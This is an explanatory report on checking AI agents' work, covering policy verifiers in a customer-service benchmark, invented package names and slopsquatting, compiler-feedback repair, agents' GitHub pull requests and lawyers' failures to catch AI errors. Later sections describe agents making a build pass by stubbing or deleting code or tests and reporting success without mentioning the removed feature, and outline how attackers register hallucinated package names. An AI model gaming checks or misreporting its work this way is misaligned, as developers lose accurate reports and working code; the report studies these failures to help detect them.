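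Much of this research uses τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, and a second language model plays the customer. In some tasks the agent has to refuse a request that the policy forbids, and in others it has to carry out an allowed request correctly. An attempt succeeds if the company's database is in the right state at the end and the conversation meets conditions written in plain language.

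*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 43 separate requirements in the airline's policy. Some concern only the details of an action, such as the limit of five passengers per booking. Others concern the conversation, such as the rule that the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" before changing any booking.

One of the 43 forbids the agent from giving information that came from neither the customer nor the tools. Sam's email would have broken that rule, but the rule counts for little in the scoring. Suppose a customer asks to change a basic-economy flight, which the policy does not allow. An agent that refuses because "changes are closed during the holiday season" has invented a policy, but it could well pass because it leaves the database as it should be.

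A company needs an agent that gets the same request right every time, so researchers usually report a strict score called Pass^4. They run each task four times and count it only if all four attempts succeed. The general formula for a task with *c* successes in *n* attempts is

Pass^*k* = (number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts)

averaged over all tasks. With *n* = 4, Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate and Pass^4 is the share of tasks without a single failure. The two can be far apart. GPT 5.4 succeeded in 64% of its attempts at the airline tasks, but only 46% of the tasks succeeded all four times. If its failures had been spread evenly at random, the second figure would have been 0.64⁴, or about 17%. The agent fails some tasks consistently, and others only now and then.

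### A check before each change to a record

In June 2026, Kang and colleagues, of the Korean university KAIST and the company DeepAuto.ai, introduced PolicyGuard, a second model that checks an agent's actions. It works like this:

1. The agent requests an operation that changes something, such as `book_reservation` or `cancel_reservation`. Requests that only read information go straight through.
2. The software holds the request and gives the verifier the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist for that operation.
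3. The verifier marks each item on the checklist as met or not met, and then passes or blocks the request.
4. If the verifier blocks it, the agent gets a message of one to three sentences about what is missing (for example, that it has not offered travel insurance or asked for confirmation). It can then ask the customer and try again.

The verifier needs the conversation because the same tool call can be right or wrong depending on what came before it. A booking made after the customer has said "yes" is the same tool call as one made without asking. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the airline's 43 requirements depended on the conversation or on information the agent should have looked up first. When they hid the conversation from a version of the verifier that had the policy but no checklist, the agent completed none of its 104 attempts at permitted changes. It had completed 26% of them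 when the verifier could read the conversation.

PolicyGuard was compared with ToolGuard, which translates the policy into fixed code that runs on each request. In every PolicyGuard run, the verifier was the same model as the agent.

| Agent | Check | Pass^4 | Forbidden requests handled correctly (of 24) | Permitted requests handled correctly (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 0.46 | 18 | 5 |
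| GPT 5.4 | Fixed code | 0.52 | 21 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 0.72 | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed code | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 0.78 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 0.48 | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed code | 0.44 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 0.60 | 24 | 6 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from forbidden requests. With PolicyGuard, every agent handled all 24 of them correctly in all four attempts. Results on permitted requests improved little, and GPT 5.4 still handled only 5 of 26 reliably.

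Fixed code made Sonnet worse because it blocked too much. It rejected 205 of the 261 changes Sonnet attempted, and Sonnet's reliable successes on permitted requests fell from 13 to 5. In this test the code had no access to the conversation, and its standard error messages often led the agents to retry blindly. Kang and colleagues write in a later paper that ToolGuard can use conversation history, so another configuration might do better. Fixed code remains a good choice for a rule that depends only on the request. For example, the shop whose bot offered 80% off didn't lose the money, because its order system rejected the discount code.

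With Sonnet as the agent, PolicyGuard also blocked 96 of 259 requests, 93 of them in tasks where the customer's request was permitted. Many of those 93 blocks may have been correct at the time, since the agent might not yet have asked for confirmation. Counting them all as errors gives a precision of 3%, but nobody can calculate the true precision from these figures because Kang and colleagues didn't label each request individually. Some blocks were clearly wrong. One verifier rejected a customer's clear agreement to both the changes and the payment because the reply was more than the single word "yes". Another required a formal offer of insurance after the customer had already declined it.

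The verifier also made the opposite mistake. In one Sonnet run, it relied on the agent's claim, rather than a record, that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 charge. The airline's booking system then rejected the payment because the balance was too low.

#### How solid the gains are

The airline test has only 50 tasks, each worth two points, so Sonnet's six-point gain amounts to three tasks. Across the three models, PolicyGuard succeeded on 20 tasks where the unchecked agent failed, and failed on 5 where the unchecked agent succeeded, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003). This calculation counts each task three times, once per model, which probably makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. For permitted requests, the count was 7 to 5, which is no evidence of an effect.

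The results for single models are less certain. The 95% interval for GPT 5.4's gain runs from 2 to 24 points, and for Gemini's from 0 to 26. Kang and colleagues ran four more attempts per task with Sonnet and found that its ordinary success rate rose by 4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5. There was almost no gain outside the airline. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard's score rose by one task in 114 at each of the other two businesses, a shop and a telephone company.

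Kang and colleagues also tested whether the agent could check its own work, which would be less trouble than using a separate verifier. They returned each pending change to the agent, running on GPT 5.4, with the same policy and checklist. The score rose from 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.58 for the separate verifier. Both checks used the same model, so the advantage seems to come from giving the review to a separate instance with no other job. But the difference is four tasks, and the test covered one model and one wording of the self-check. A verifier that uses the same model as the agent may also miss the same errors, which a later section discusses.

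The verifier added only about one cent to the average conversation with GPT 5.4, and 13 seconds to an average task of 32 seconds. Using the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the verifier removed nearly all of the delay but lowered the score to 0.52. When simulated customers claimed that a supervisor named Mark had already approved their request, the agent with PolicyGuard still handled 21 of the 24 forbidden requests correctly every time, compared with 18 for the agent alone.

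All three agents are older than the leading models at the end of 2026, and those newer models may need less help. The customers were simulated, and real customers may be less clear about what they want.

### Guiding the whole procedure

A check on record changes comes late in the conversation and misses mistakes that don't involve changing a record. At a telephone company, for example, an agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which setting to change and then test the connection, all without changing a record. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), published in August 2026 by the same researchers, is designed for such procedures. It uses a language model to turn the policy into a flow chart of steps and decisions. Before the agent answers each customer message, a verifier works out which steps have been completed and tells the agent what to do next. The verifier counts a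 fact as established only if a tool result confirms it.

| Company (tasks) | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Shop (114) | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telephone company (114) | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |

These are Pass^4 scores with GPT 5.4 as agent and verifier. PolicyGuide tripled the score at the telephone company, where just over half of the policy's requirements must be met in a set order. At the shop, where very few must be, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. PolicyGuide reliably handled 22 of the airline's 24 forbidden requests, while PolicyGuard reliably handled all of them. With Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the two designs tied at 0.78.

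Giving the agent the flow chart without a verifier worked much less well. On a smaller set of 40 tasks from the telephone company, the agent's score rose only from 0.250 to 0.325, compared with 0.675 for the full system. At the shop it fell from 0.575 to 0.350. This is consistent with the self-check result, since an agent serving a customer seems to be a poor judge of its own compliance.

An agent can also skip required steps and still score well on τ²-bench by reaching the right final state. Kang and colleagues wrote separate rules for the order of events in the telephone tasks. The unchecked agent both succeeded and followed the procedure in 17.5% of attempts, compared with 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide's extra supervision costs about 40 cents per conversation, far more than PolicyGuard's.

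### Sam's email under each design

None of these designs was built to stop an email like Sam's, and probably none of them would have. Fixed code that runs when a subscription or account changes would not have run, because the email changed neither. PolicyGuard would not have examined the email either. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not check spoken commitments, giving the example of an agent that promises a refund without issuing one. The Air Canada chatbot's advice would have passed for the same reason.

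A developer could get around this by requiring approval for emails, so that the verifier checks Sam's draft before the customer sees it. But PolicyGuard's verifier checks whether an action complies with the policy, and the email doesn't violate a policy that never mentions devices, so the verifier might well approve it. It would need a stricter instruction that every rule in the reply must appear in the policy.

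PolicyGuide's verifier runs before the agent writes each reply, including replies that change nothing. It would have run when the customer asked about the logouts, and if its flow chart had a branch for login problems, it could have advised the agent to check the account or pass the case to an engineer. However, the verifier does not check the draft, so an agent could receive sound advice and still add a sentence about one device per subscription. A flow chart made from the written policy may also have no branch for a fault that nobody at the company knows about.

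### A quoted passage for every rule

A check aimed at invented policies has to look at what the agent tells the customer. One way to build it is to require evidence for each rule:

1. A model splits the draft reply into statements and picks out those about what customers may do, must do or must pay, and about why something happened.
2. For each of these, the agent has to supply a passage from the company's current documents, copied word for word.
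3. An ordinary program searches the documents for that passage. If it isn't there, the agent has made it up or changed it, and the reply stops.
4. A second model or a person judges whether the passage supports the statement.
5. If there is no suitable passage, the customer gets a short note that a colleague will answer, and the question goes to that colleague with the draft attached.

The second or third step would most likely have stopped Sam's reply, because no document limited subscriptions to one device. The program at the third step is hard to get around, because it searches for an exact string of words and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

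The fourth step is the weak one. Suppose Cursor's terms had said "each subscription covers one user". The agent could quote this accurately in support of its rule about devices, and the program would find the quotation in the terms. A reviewer, human or automated, would still have to notice that the clause limits users, not devices. Legal citations have the same problem when a real court case does not support the argument, and models that check them still miss a fair number of these errors.

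The first step also matters, because a check that covered only rules would still have allowed Sam to blame the logouts on a weak internet connection. That explanation would have been false too, and as unhelpful as the invented policy.

#### What the measurements cover

PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide have been tested on completed tasks, so their results contain no detection rate or false-positive rate for invented rules. The closest evidence on the judgement in the fourth step of a passage check comes from the tests of legal citations described in the previous section, though a returns policy is much shorter than a court decision and probably easier to check. The closest evidence on the hand-over to a person comes from *Context2Agent Bench*, in which most groups of agents didn't ask anyone after a rule was deleted. The software should therefore force the hand-over instead of leaving it to the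 agent.

Deciding when to hand a customer over to a person is difficult even for a separate verifier. Kang and colleagues examined 18 failures under PolicyGuide and traced 10 of them to the verifier handing the customer over too early. In the other 8, the agent failed to hand the customer over when it should have. Simply escalating more often would reduce the second kind of failure but increase the first.

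The workload depends on how many false alarms a company can accept. If the check performed like the imaginary citation checker in the first section, and 2% of replies contained an invented rule, staff would receive 116 questions from every 1,000 replies, and only 18 would involve an invented rule. At five minutes each, that is nearly ten hours of work, but a company that would otherwise answer all 1,000 by hand would still save a lot of time. A false alarm here just makes the customer wait longer for a correct answer, whereas in a check of scientific references it can lead to an accusation of fraud.

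Companies can get fewer alarms by starting their checks with the replies where a false rule would be most expensive, such as those about refunds, fees and cancellations. They can also have the agent insert the approved wording in these replies instead of paraphrasing it, so the meaning is less likely to change.

### When the policy is incomplete or contradicts itself

The check is limited by the documents it relies on. Companies write down restrictions more often than permissions, so the correct answer to the Cursor user, that customers may use several machines, might not have had a supporting passage either. A strict check would then have blocked the true reply as well as the false one. This is acceptable if a person answers quickly and adds the answer to the documents, so that the check can pass it next time. Otherwise, staff will have to keep answering the same question.

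Contradictions are more dangerous, since they let a false reply through. In Moffatt's case, the chatbot's answer contradicted a page on the airline's website. If that answer came from an approved script, an agent quoting the script would have passed the first three steps of the check, and the fourth too if the reviewer saw only the quoted passage. The check therefore has to search for passages that contradict the reply as well as those that support it. Someone at the airline also has to decide which document takes priority. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have trusted the page over the chatbot, and a program can't choose between them any better unless each document has a date and an owner.

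Verifiers can also invent policies. A language model writes PolicyGuard's checklists, and Kang and colleagues compared the airline checklist with the original policy by hand. Of its 48 items, 2 had no basis in the policy, and 3 more were stricter than the policy in some respect. One of the unfounded items required the agent to explain the timing of a refund before acting, although the policy mentions the timing only as a fact. The checklist also allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four, and omitted a ban on changing cabins after part of a trip was complete. Another model had already reviewed the checklist for such errors.

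PolicyGuard's verifier receives the original policy along with the checklist, which limits the damage but doesn't guarantee that the verifier will follow the right one. Kang and colleagues similarly warn that PolicyGuide's flow charts may copy errors from the policy or add restrictions it does not contain, and recommend that the people responsible for the policy review the charts. This might take an afternoon for a 167-line document like the airline's, but a company with hundreds of help pages would have to repeat the review every time one changed.

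## Code that does not compile and what the compiler catches

A compiler is a much firmer check than a written policy, and an agent can use the compiler's error messages to fix its mistakes. Models now write code with correct syntax almost every time, but their projects still fail to start fairly often. A program that does start may not do what the developer wanted.

### From source code to a running program

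In a language such as C, the compiler translates each source file separately. Another program, the linker, then joins the translated files and connects each function call to that function's code. If a program calls `is_prime` and no file defines it, the linker stops with an error.

Most programs also use *packages*, bundles of code that other people have published. The packages a program needs are its *dependencies*. Developers list them in a file, such as `requirements.txt` in Python or `package.json` in JavaScript, and an installer downloads them from a public *registry*. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Packages have dependencies of their own, so a program can need many more packages than its developers list. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning project that listed three packages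 and loaded 52 when it ran.

A person or agent who wants to change a shared program usually submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can inspect. A *continuous integration* (CI) service then builds the changed program on a fresh machine and runs the project's tests. The machine is fresh because a developer's own computer may still have a package from earlier work, and the program would then run there but fail on machines without it. CI may also check the formatting or scan for security flaws. The maintainers, who are responsible for the project, look at the results and decide whether to *merge* the change into the program.

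### Causes of build failure

Most failed builds have one of five causes:

- Syntax errors. The text breaks the grammar of the language, for example because a bracket is missing.
- Calls to functions that do not exist, like the invented `parseAnyDate`.
- Outdated interfaces. A package's interface is the set of functions it offers and the inputs they take. Developers change it between versions, and a model may have learned an old one.
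- Undeclared dependencies. The code uses a real package that is missing from the dependency file.
- Invented package names. The code needs a package that no registry has.

A C or Java compiler finds most of these errors before the program runs. In Python, many of them appear only at runtime, so Python teams depend more on tests.

Undeclared and invented packages produce much the same error, a message that a module cannot be found. The usual fix is to install the missing package, which is right for a real package but can be dangerous for an invented one.

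### Invented packages and slopsquatting

If an agent invents a package name that nobody has registered, the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. But anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a model for a lot of code, collect the package names it invents, and publish malicious packages under those names. Security researchers call this attack *slopsquatting*. The next agent that invents one of those names will install the attacker's code. The build then succeeds, so no error exposes the mistake.

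*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large measurement of the problem. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. On average, the share of named packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models.

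| Model | Invented, share of packages named | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share of affected answers partly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, is now level with the commercial ones, which have hardly improved on the 3.59% rate of the best model in the 2024 study. For all five models, 4% to 6% of Python answers are affected, compared with about 1% or less of JavaScript answers.

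These figures replace higher ones from Churilov's earlier versions, which had counted some correct code as wrong. In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the package's name in the registry. For example, a program that uses PyYAML contains the line `import yaml`. Removing such cases and checking names against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The corrected rates could be too low, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have seen them in training. Churilov tested the models without tools, and an agent that searches the registry before it writes code might invent fewer names.

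Slopsquatting works only if models repeat the package names they invent, which they do. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models with a single package. But attackers have registered few invented names so far. Within six months, people had registered real packages under 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%), and at least one of those packages carried malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep the names from attackers. Churilov had accidentally published the 104 shared names, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. One was registered, a rate similar to that of the unpublished names, but the comparison could have detected only a large effect. Models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

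Small models that developers run on their own computers invent far more packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Giving the models retrieved information cut this to 11.5%.

Looking up each name in the registry before installing it catches a wrong name only if no attacker has registered it, as Spracklen and colleagues point out. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names produced by small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, so a lookup would have passed those names. A stricter rule is to let agents install only packages that the team already uses, and to have a person approve anything new.

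It is hard to establish how much malware reaches people this way. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported nearly 800 malicious npm packages in a single campaign and quoted a researcher who thought the names might be AI inventions or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes names that combine recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words. Such names look more like the bulk output of a script than a collection of names that a model had made up.

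### One round of compiler feedback

When a build fails, the agent can read the error and try again. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) measures how much this helps. The study had 16 models write C programs for 699 tasks from Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same programming problems in many languages. Each model first had a single attempt at every task. In a separate run, the software compiled each program and, if that failed, gave the model its own code and the compiler's message and asked for a repair, up to a total of five attempts per task.

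One of the tasks is to break a number into its prime factors. A simplified first attempt might look like this:

```c
#include <stdio.h>

int main(void) {
    int n = 12;
    for (int p = 2; p <= n; p++)
        while (is_prime(p) && n % p == 0) {
            printf("%d ", p);
            n /= p;
        }
    return 0;
}
```

C has no built-in function called `is_prime`, and the program doesn't define one. The build stops with a message like this:

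```
undefined reference to `is_prime'
```

The message names the missing function, so the repair is fairly clear. The model adds a definition above `main`:

```c
int is_prime(int k) {
    for (int d = 2; d * d <= k; d++)
        if (k % d == 0) return 0;
    return k > 1;
}
```

The program now compiles and prints "2 2 3". Only 4 of the 16 models produced a program that compiled for this task in a single attempt, but 13 did with feedback. The task description may have caused some of the failures, because it allows programmers to assume that a function for testing primes exists. A program that calls this function without defining it cannot be linked.

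The gains over all 699 tasks varied widely. The table shows six of the 16 models. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

| Model | Parameters | Compiled, one attempt | Compiled, with feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 2 | 135 million | 2.9% | 12.7% | 9.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 32.9% | 38.2% | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 18.0% | 97.4% | 79.4 |
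| Code Llama | 7 billion | 48.2% | 78.8% | 30.6 |
| GPT OSS | 20 billion | 84.3% | 97.7% | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 92.0% | 99.9% | 7.9 |

Llama 3.3 failed on only one of 699 tasks. The most striking gain, Qwen's 79.4 points, probably came more from replacing whole answers than from repairing code. Qwen changed an average of 338 lines between its first and second attempts, while most models changed fewer than 30. Its first answers had almost nothing in common with the reference solutions, and many may have contained little usable code.

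Compiler feedback helped most when the error message pointed directly to the repair. On the tasks that improved most, errors from undefined references fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75%. Cases where the model wrote in the wrong language, usually Python, fell by only 44%. A C compiler given Python returns a list of syntax errors, none of which identifies the language as the problem. By the third attempt, all but the two smallest models had produced at least 92% of the programs they would eventually get to compile, so an agent that has failed three or four times should probably hand the problem to somebody else.

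With feedback, more programs compiled, but only a few more were fully correct. Kjellberg and colleagues examined the answers to three tasks by hand. According to their table, feedback cut the number of incorrect programs from 26 to 14 of 48, but raised the number of fully correct ones only from 12 to 16. Most of the improvement was from incorrect to partly correct. The prime program above shows how this can happen. The task requires a solution for numbers of any size, but on most computers a C `int` stops at about 2.1 billion. The repaired program therefore doesn't meet the requirement, and no compiler will report this.

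The models in this experiment were mostly small or old, and every program fitted in one file, so the single-attempt rates are a poor guide to the agents companies use now.

### Current models and whole projects

Veracode, which sells software security tools, regularly tests models on programming tasks. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that the share of answers with correct syntax rose from about 50% in 2023 to 95%. By July, the share was about 100%, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). The models were tested without an agent's tools or a compiler to correct them.

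Code with correct syntax can still fail to build, for example because it calls a function that a package removed last month. Vercel constantly deals with this problem in v0, its website-building agent. In January 2026, Vercel's *How we made v0 an effective coding agent* reported that model-written code had errors "as often as 10% of the time" before automatic repair. Vercel counts a result as successful if the preview shows a working website rather than an error or a blank screen.

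Some of the errors involve icons, because v0's default icon library changes every week and models often reference icons that it has removed or never had. Vercel's software checks each icon against the current library and, if it is missing, substitutes the one with the closest meaning while the model is still writing. For example, `VercelLogo` becomes `Triangle`, which works because Vercel's logo is a triangle. For another company, the closest icon might be wrong, and the site would display it without an error.

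Other repairs happen after the model has finished. One program scans the code for packages missing from `package.json` and adds them. Without a separate check on the names, it could add invented packages too. Vercel reports that its whole system can raise the success rate by a double-digit amount. If only 10% of results have errors, a perfect repair system can add at most ten points, so either the error rate is sometimes higher or the two figures measure different things.

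Failures are more common when an agent has to deliver a complete project. Vangala and colleagues gave Claude Code, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex 100 tasks each. The instructions asked for all the code, a full list of dependencies and a project that would run in a clean environment. The researchers then installed each project on a freshly reset machine, using only the packages the agent had listed.

| Agent | Python (of 40) | JavaScript (of 35) | Java (of 25) | All (of 100) |
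|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 32 | 21 | 20 | 73 |
| Gemini | 40 | 25 | 7 | 72 |
| Codex | 35 | 19 | 6 | 60 |

Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran as delivered. The rate was 89.2% for Python and 44.0% for Java, whose build files are much more complicated. Claude Code did far better than the other agents in Java, but each agent had only 25 Java projects, so the exact figures are uncertain.

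Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures, despite the study's emphasis on dependencies. Faulty code, including wrong file paths, uninitialised variables and malformed Java build files, caused 50. Another 16 projects were too badly formed to process. The 95 also include 14 projects that ran but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully. Counting those 14 as working would raise the overall success rate to 73%.

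These agents date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. An agent could also have found many of the failures itself. Vangala and colleagues recommend that agents test their projects in clean environments before handing them over, which would give them the kind of feedback that helped the models in the C experiment. A developer needed about 15 minutes on average to debug a failed project.

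### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Real projects put agents' code through continuous integration and human review. Three studies from a 2026 conference on software repositories examined how that code fares, and their findings seem at first to disagree. All three use the same dataset of 33,596 pull requests from five agents to public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, which users give to bookmark a project or show approval.

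Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) looked at all of the agents' proposed changes in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* Maintainers merged 71.5% of them, but the rate ranged from 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot to 82.6% for Codex. Unmerged changes tended to be larger and to fail more checks. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge, which would reduce a 71.5% chance of being merged to about 68%. The failed checks may not be the cause, because a badly designed change is likely both to fail checks and to annoy the maintainers.

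Ehsani and colleagues also read 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible. In 99 of them, about 17%, a failed build or test led to the rejection. A person or program closed 228 without any meaningful human attention, and 142 duplicated other work.

Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, considered only the 8,106 pull requests meant to fix a fault. They examined 326 of those that maintainers had closed without merging and found that build failures were the reason for just 7 (2.1%) and failed tests for 59 (18.1%).

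Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, report that maintainers rejected 46.41% of agents' fixes. Alam and colleagues' figure, drawn from the same records, is 26.1%. Abujadallah and colleagues left out Codex, which has by far the highest merge rate, because they could not determine how much it had contributed to each fix. They also left out fixes still awaiting a decision. The table shows how much these two choices affect the rejection rate.

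| Fixes counted | Rejected | Total | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agents, undecided fixes included | 2,113 | 8,106 | 26.1% |
| All five agents, decided fixes only | 2,113 | 7,380 | 28.6% |
| Without Codex, undecided fixes included | 1,497 | 3,768 | 39.7% |
| Without Codex, decided fixes only | 1,497 | 3,225 | 46.4% |

The disagreement about failed builds has a similar explanation. Ehsani and colleagues put builds and tests in one category and reported 17%. Counted the same way, Alam and colleagues' figure would be about 20%. Abujadallah and colleagues also combine builds and tests, but they attribute only 6.9% of rejections to continuous integration. Alam and colleagues' sample gives a similar figure if Codex, which produced 50 of the 59 test failures, is excluded. Builds and tests then account for 12 of the remaining 235 rejections, or about 5%.

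All these percentages depend on what maintainers wrote down. Abujadallah and colleagues found no clear reason for 151 of their 306 rejected fixes, and some of those may have failed a build without anyone mentioning it. The records also omit every build failure that the compiler caught and the agent repaired before submitting the change. Still, the studies suggest that maintainers rarely reject an agent's change just because it doesn't build. Failed tests, wrong fixes, duplicated work and lack of attention are all more common reasons.

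### What a successful build leaves open

A successful build is not evidence that code is secure, because insecure code usually compiles. In Veracode's July tests, only 56% of the models' answers were free of the security flaws it tested for, almost the same as a year earlier. *AI writes half our code now* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that models avoided SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, 83% of the time. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, only 15% of the time. Veracode gave the models no security instructions. It also sells products that fix such flaws, so it benefits from an alarming result, but the gap between these results and the models' near-perfect syntax rate is too large to dismiss.

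An agent can also get code to compile by removing the part that causes the error. Suppose the developer asked for a program that reads dates from a spreadsheet, and the build fails at the call to `parseAnyDate`. The agent has several ways to make the error go away:

- It can find the real function, `parseDate`, and call that.
- It can write its own `parseAnyDate` that always returns today's date.
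- It can delete the line, so that the program opens the spreadsheet and reads no dates.

All three versions build, but only the first does what the developer asked for. If the agent's instructions are only to make the build pass, the other two also satisfy them, and deleting a line is often the least work. The agent may then truthfully report that it fixed the build without mentioning that it removed the feature. Some models similarly fail to mention obstacles in OpenAI's tests.

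Deleting code is sometimes harmless, which makes it hard to ban. In the prime factor program, the agent could have removed the call to `is_prime` without changing the output, because the loop divides out the small factors first and any number that still divides `n` must be prime. A compiler cannot distinguish this deletion from one that removes the whole feature.

Tests can catch the bad repairs if somebody has written one for the feature. A test that opens a spreadsheet containing 3 March 2021 and expects that date back would fail on both. But an agent that can edit the tests can delete this one, which is why GitHub warns reviewers about missing tests. Teams can keep the important tests where the agent has no permission to change them. They can also have the software list every function and test that a change removes, and require the agent to explain each removal.

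Tests also miss structural faults, which are flaws in how a program fits together, such as a new function that no other part of the program ever calls. In a 2026 study of 336 generated changes, researchers found 67 of these faults, or about one for every five changes. Tests, scanners and type checks, which establish whether each function receives the right kind of data, together caught 2 of the 67. A test checks what a program does with some particular input, and a badly organised program can still return the right answer, even though it will be harder to change later.

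METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review agents' patches that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench repair test. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and they could not revise their patches after comments as a human contributor normally would, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what agents can achieve with feedback.

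Newer tests are meant to measure the maintainers' standard directly. In October 2026, Cognition, the company behind the agent Devin, launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. In Anthropic's November comparison, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. Veracode had found in July that models almost always wrote code that compiled.

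## Human approval and why it misses errors

The maintainers in METR's review caught problems that automatic tests had missed, and many organisations have a person give final approval to an agent's work in the hope of the same result. The approver decides whether to file the agent's brief with the court, send its reply to the customer or merge its code into the shared program. Lawyers do this whenever they sign a filing. When a signed filing turns out to contain errors, a judge often asks who read what and when, so court records are the best source on how approval fails.

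### Reading and checking

In the brief that misreports Dana Whitlock's article on ferry luggage claims, the sentence makes sense and the reference looks complete. An approver who reads only the brief can't check the sentence without opening the article. Checking a support reply means finding the clause in the returns policy that sets the 14-day limit. Checking code means building it on a clean machine and running it on a spreadsheet whose dates the approver already knows.

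Reading for plausibility is a poor test because a model's inventions are plausible too. If an approver is as likely to doubt a real citation as a false one, the citations they doubt are no more likely to be false than citations picked at random. For example, if 2% of all citations are false, 2% of the doubted ones would be false too.

People also stop checking partway through. After a court caught false quotations in a brief, one of the lawyers responsible wrote in a bar journal, "I checked the cases but not the quotes." In a response that appears in *Lawyers' bar journal article discussing their AI hallucination errors*, the judge did not accept that the lawyer had "checked" those cases at all.

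### Sullivan & Cromwell

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, one of its partners, Andrew Dietderich, told the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations. His letter, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), describes three safeguards that should have prevented this:

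- Lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI tools, and the firm tracks who has finished them. The training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything".
- The firm's manual requires lawyers to check every citation and answer they get from an AI program.
- A separate review covers the citations in legal documents, whoever or whatever wrote them.

The lawyers had not followed the AI policy. The citation review then missed the AI's errors, along with other errors that Dietderich attributed at least partly to people. Insurance Journal (2026) noted that he did not explain how the review worked or name the AI program.

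The firm's list of corrections ran to three pages and about three dozen errors, some of them clerical, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. A search for the case name would have missed many of them. For *In re Team Systems International*, a real case, the firm replaced a fluent quotation about a defendant who "obscured the disposition of estate assets" with two short phrases. A reviewer would have had to open the decision to notice the error.

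Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. They had a good reason to look for faults in the motion, while a colleague doing a second review may assume that the first lawyer has already done the work. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that Boies Schiller's own lawyers had failed earlier in the year to catch a co-counsel's AI errors in a case against Amazon. That fits this explanation, but two incidents are not much evidence, and opponents often miss errors too.

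### Lawyers who signed without reading

In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, sanctioned all four lawyers in a dispute over legal fees. The city's lawyers had cited four cases that did not exist, and their opponents had cited two. Neither side had pointed out the other's fabricated citations. The court discovered them when it could not find the cases.

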